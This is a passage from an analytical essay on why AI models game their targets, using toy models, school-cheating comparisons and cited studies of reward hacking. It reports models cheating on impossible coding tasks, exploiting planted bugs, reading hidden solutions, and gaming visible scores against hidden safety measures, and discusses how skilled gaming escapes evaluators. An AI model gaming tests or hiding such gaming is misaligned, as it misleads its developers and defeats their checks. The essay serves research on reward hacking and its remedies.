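If agents game targets because they can't meet them honestly, more capable systems should have less need to. That premise fits the rise in cheating in Chicago's weak classes after 1996 and the finding that some AI models cheated more when researchers made the same task harder.

The same pattern sometimes appears in training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), some models began to cheat when their honest performance levelled off, and others when it dropped. They may have started cheating because they had stopped improving. But cheating can also cause the drop, because a model that fakes its answers practises the real task less, so the timing alone doesn't show which caused the other.

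The economist Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, objects more broadly to the idea that smarter agents cause more trouble. Economists have studied for decades how agents take advantage of their employers, but according to Hanson, they haven't found that smarter agents are more of a problem, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses are typically modest. Hanson doubts, for example, that a 12-year-old monarch would do better with stupid advisers.

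Hanson was replying to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who worries that machine learning will make easily measured goals much easier to pursue than hard-to-measure ones. On that view, the proxies society relies on could gradually become worse measures of what people want, even as reported results improve.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, think the economic literature provides little evidence either way. After an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do, and small changes in the assumptions can completely change the results. Carlier and Davidson expect agents to gain more at the principal's expense if tasks become more complex or harder to monitor, but less if many AI systems compete for the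 same work. In the comments, Hanson replied that critics could dismiss any economic theory for relying on assumptions.

Even if Hanson is right, more capable agents might still game more. A brilliant adviser could steal twice as much as a mediocre one and still leave the monarch richer. Counting the targets that AI systems game therefore doesn't show whether people are better off using them.

### What happens when the target moves

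A calculation shows when each forecast would be right. Suppose an agent's honest score is k and it can close a gap of up to k/2 by gaming, so both abilities grow together, as the skill argument assumes. As in the earlier model with a fixed target, the agent games only if its honest score falls short of the target and gaming can close the gap. The table compares a target that stays at 60 with targets that rise in proportion to k.

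| Honest score k | Largest gap it can close | Target fixed at 60 | Target of 1.2k | Target of 2k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | gives up | games | gives up |
| 40 | 20 | games | games | gives up |
| 50 | 25 | games | games | gives up |
| 60 | 30 | meets it honestly | games | gives up |
| 80 | 40 | meets it honestly | games | gives up |

With the target fixed at 60, the agent games when k is at least 40 but below 60. If the target is 1.2k, the agent games at every level of k, because the gap is 0.2k and it can close up to 0.5k. If the target is 2k, it never games, because the gap is too large to close. In general, if the target is ck, the agent games whenever c is above 1 and no more than 1.5. More capability can therefore start gaming, end it or make no difference, depending on how the difficulty of the work changes.

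On a fixed set of tasks, gaming can rise and then fall as agents become more capable. Suppose the targets are spread evenly between 0 and 120. An agent with k = 40 will game the targets between 40 and 60, which are 17% of the total. At k = 80 it games a third, at k = 100 it games 17% again, and at k = 120 it games none. As with weak and strong schools, the trend a study finds can therefore depend on which models it compares.

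The calculation also depends on how gaming ability grows. If the largest gap an agent can close by gaming stays at 10, it stops gaming a target of 1.2k once k passes 50. If large fakes are as easy as small ones, it games the target of 2k as well. The impossible coding tasks suggest that this is often true of AI models, so we shouldn't rely on very hard targets to make them give up.

Developers often make training problems harder as the model improves. Reinforcement learning typically compares several attempts at the same problem, so if they all pass or all fail, no attempt is better than the others. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes earlier work showing that models learn most from problems they solve some of the time.

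Developers therefore select problems to suit the model. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) keeps problems that its model solved in at most 80% of attempts, with a stricter limit of 40% for some of the training, and removes those it never solved. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) measures the model again before each round, so the range of difficulty can move with its ability. These problems are more like a target of 1.2k than one fixed at 60, because the model often fails but isn't hopelessly far from succeeding.

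This is a little like Soviet planners basing next year's quota on this year's output. The risk is somewhat different because a model that solves a problem in 40% of attempts can sometimes solve it honestly. In everyday use, people also tend to give harder jobs to better tools, though many routine tasks will stay the same. Gaming could then disappear from routine work but continue on the hardest work, where results are also harder to check.

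### Where people and AI systems differ

Atlanta's teachers feared for their jobs, but training can strengthen gaming in AI models without any such fear. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers had language models play simple text-based games with a visible score and a hidden one that measured safety. Before training on the games, the models did well on the visible score and worse on the hidden one, and reinforcement learning widened the gap. The models could already find a strategy that scored well, and they settled on it before discovering a safer one.

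This weakens the comparison with frightened teachers, but a shortfall may still matter. Training favours cheating when honest attempts fail or score lower, but not when they already get full marks. In the safety games, the models could score highly without behaving as intended, so they fell short on something the visible score didn't measure.

Something that works like fear may also exist in some models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They identified the pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion, then strengthened or weakened some of these patterns while the model worked. IT Brief New Zealand reports that on impossible coding tasks, the "desperate" pattern grew stronger after repeated failures, and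 that the model cheated more when the researchers strengthened it.

This suggests that repeated failure can change a model's behaviour in a way that resembles the effect of pressure, though Sofroniew and colleagues stress that it doesn't mean the model feels anything. Threats in a model's instructions evidently have much less effect, since they barely changed how often the models in the puzzle experiment cheated.

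Gaming for convenience seems to need no pressure at all. An AI model, like a person, may copy an answer it could have worked out, because copying takes fewer steps. But even this kind of gaming depends on whether the work gets harder as ability grows. In the earlier model of working and faking, the skilled gamer saved 16 by faking part of an 8-point gap, which outweighed the fixed burden of 10. If its abilities to work and to fake both double, the saving falls to 8 and the agent stays honest. If the gap also grows to about 11.3 points, the saving returns to 16 and the agent games again.

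Skilled gaming may also go undetected. Suppose the true rate of gaming doubles from 10% to 20% of tasks as models improve, while the share that evaluators catch falls from 80% to 30%. The observed rate would fall from 8% to 6%. Chicago's method had the same weakness, but AI researchers can plant a loophole and record every use of it, as Roth and colleagues did. That works well for the loopholes they think of, but a model's response to one loophole doesn't reliably predict its response to another. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, read a hidden solution in 1.8% of runs and exploited a planted bug in 36%. A more capable system might also find a loophole that its evaluators hadn't considered.

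Norms and laws restrain people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a worker whose contract pays for carrying boxes across a room and says nothing about a vase that later appears in the way. The worker walks around the vase, knowing that breaking it would be wrong and that they might lose money or their job. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks it over. If AI systems lack these restraints, they could game their targets more than people with similar ability and incentives.

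Modern language models have learned more about norms than that robot had, because they are trained on human writing. Many of the models that broke rules in the workplace tests later judged their own conduct unethical. Beigi and colleagues think safety training may partly stop a model from using what it has learned about fooling a test. But having learned a norm didn't stop the workplace models from breaking it, and Atlanta's teachers changed answers even though they knew it was wrong.

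Courts and punishment restrain people, but they may not work on a powerful AI system. Stuart Armstrong made this objection to Hanson in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, and Carlier and Davidson agree that most economic models assume someone can enforce the contract. They think the assumption is reasonable while AI systems are about as capable as people, or if other powerful AI systems do the enforcing. For now, developers can retrain or withdraw a model if they catch it cheating.

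### Remedies for a shortfall

If falling short of a target drives gaming, developers should set targets that a system can reach honestly. *P1-VL* (2026), a study of training models on physics problems, warns that badly written questions can lead to reward hacking. The researchers tried to repair problems that the model had never solved instead of training on them as they were. Some of these problems may just be difficult, so removing them all would also remove some useful practice.

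Developers can also weaken the reward for the measured result. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a 1991 study in which the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued that it may be better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by test scores, so that they don't neglect what the tests can't measure. Similarly, if designers can't reliably reward a self-driving car for consideration toward other drivers, they may need to weaken its reward for speed, which would probably make the car slower.

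Letting models report failure instead of faking success greatly reduced cheating by some of them in the impossible coding tasks. If developers offer this option in training, they have to decide how much a report of failure should score. Suppose a pass scores 1, an honest failure 0 and a caught cheat −1. If checks miss 80% of cheats, cheating scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, so reporting failure would have to score more than 0.6 to be the better choice. But a model that maximised its score would then also report failure on any problem it had less than a 60% chance of solving, including all the problems in Motif's stricter range.

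Better checks would solve this problem. If they caught half of all cheating attempts, cheating would earn nothing on average, and a reward of 0.1 for reporting would be enough to make reporting the better choice. The model would still attempt any problem it had more than a 10% chance of solving. So even if falling short is the motive for cheating, the measure has to be fairly hard to game.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an AI system's willingness to ask for human input might show whether its goals match its designer's, because a system with different goals loses more when humans correct it. They recognise that a strategic system could ask for help only on matters where it already agreed with people. Designers would therefore need to look at what the system asked about as well as how often it asked.

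### Remedies for skilled gaming

If skill drives gaming, evaluations must get harder to game as systems improve. Wang and Huang recommend adding new checks whenever developers give an agent new tools, and testing whether the agent can make its work harder to evaluate. They also recommend training the agent to put less weight on the measured score and more on the developer's aims, and they argue that each approach makes the other more valuable. Hidden tests like those Zhao and colleagues used can also help, provided the system can't learn what is in them.

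Using several measures at once is another option. Thomas and Uminsky cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which replaced billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses, including the quality of work and mentoring. They also recommend listening to the people affected, who may notice harm that no measure covers. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) similarly proposes training an AI system against a set of plausible measures that all correlate reasonably well with the true goal.

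Extra measures help less if they share a weakness. England's star ratings combined several targets, but most concerned waiting times, and hospitals still gamed them. Thomas and Uminsky also advise against combining measures into a single score, but a single score is easier to avoid when judging a law firm's staff than when training a model. Wang and Huang warn that a single overall score leaves a system free to vary its work in any way the score doesn't reflect.

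Marklund and colleagues suggest limiting capability itself. In their model, the right limit both prevents a catastrophe and produces valuable results. But if systems game tasks mainly because they fall short of what is required, a less capable system given the same work would game more of it, unless the work was too hard for it to fake. A developer who limits a system's capability should therefore also give it easier tasks.
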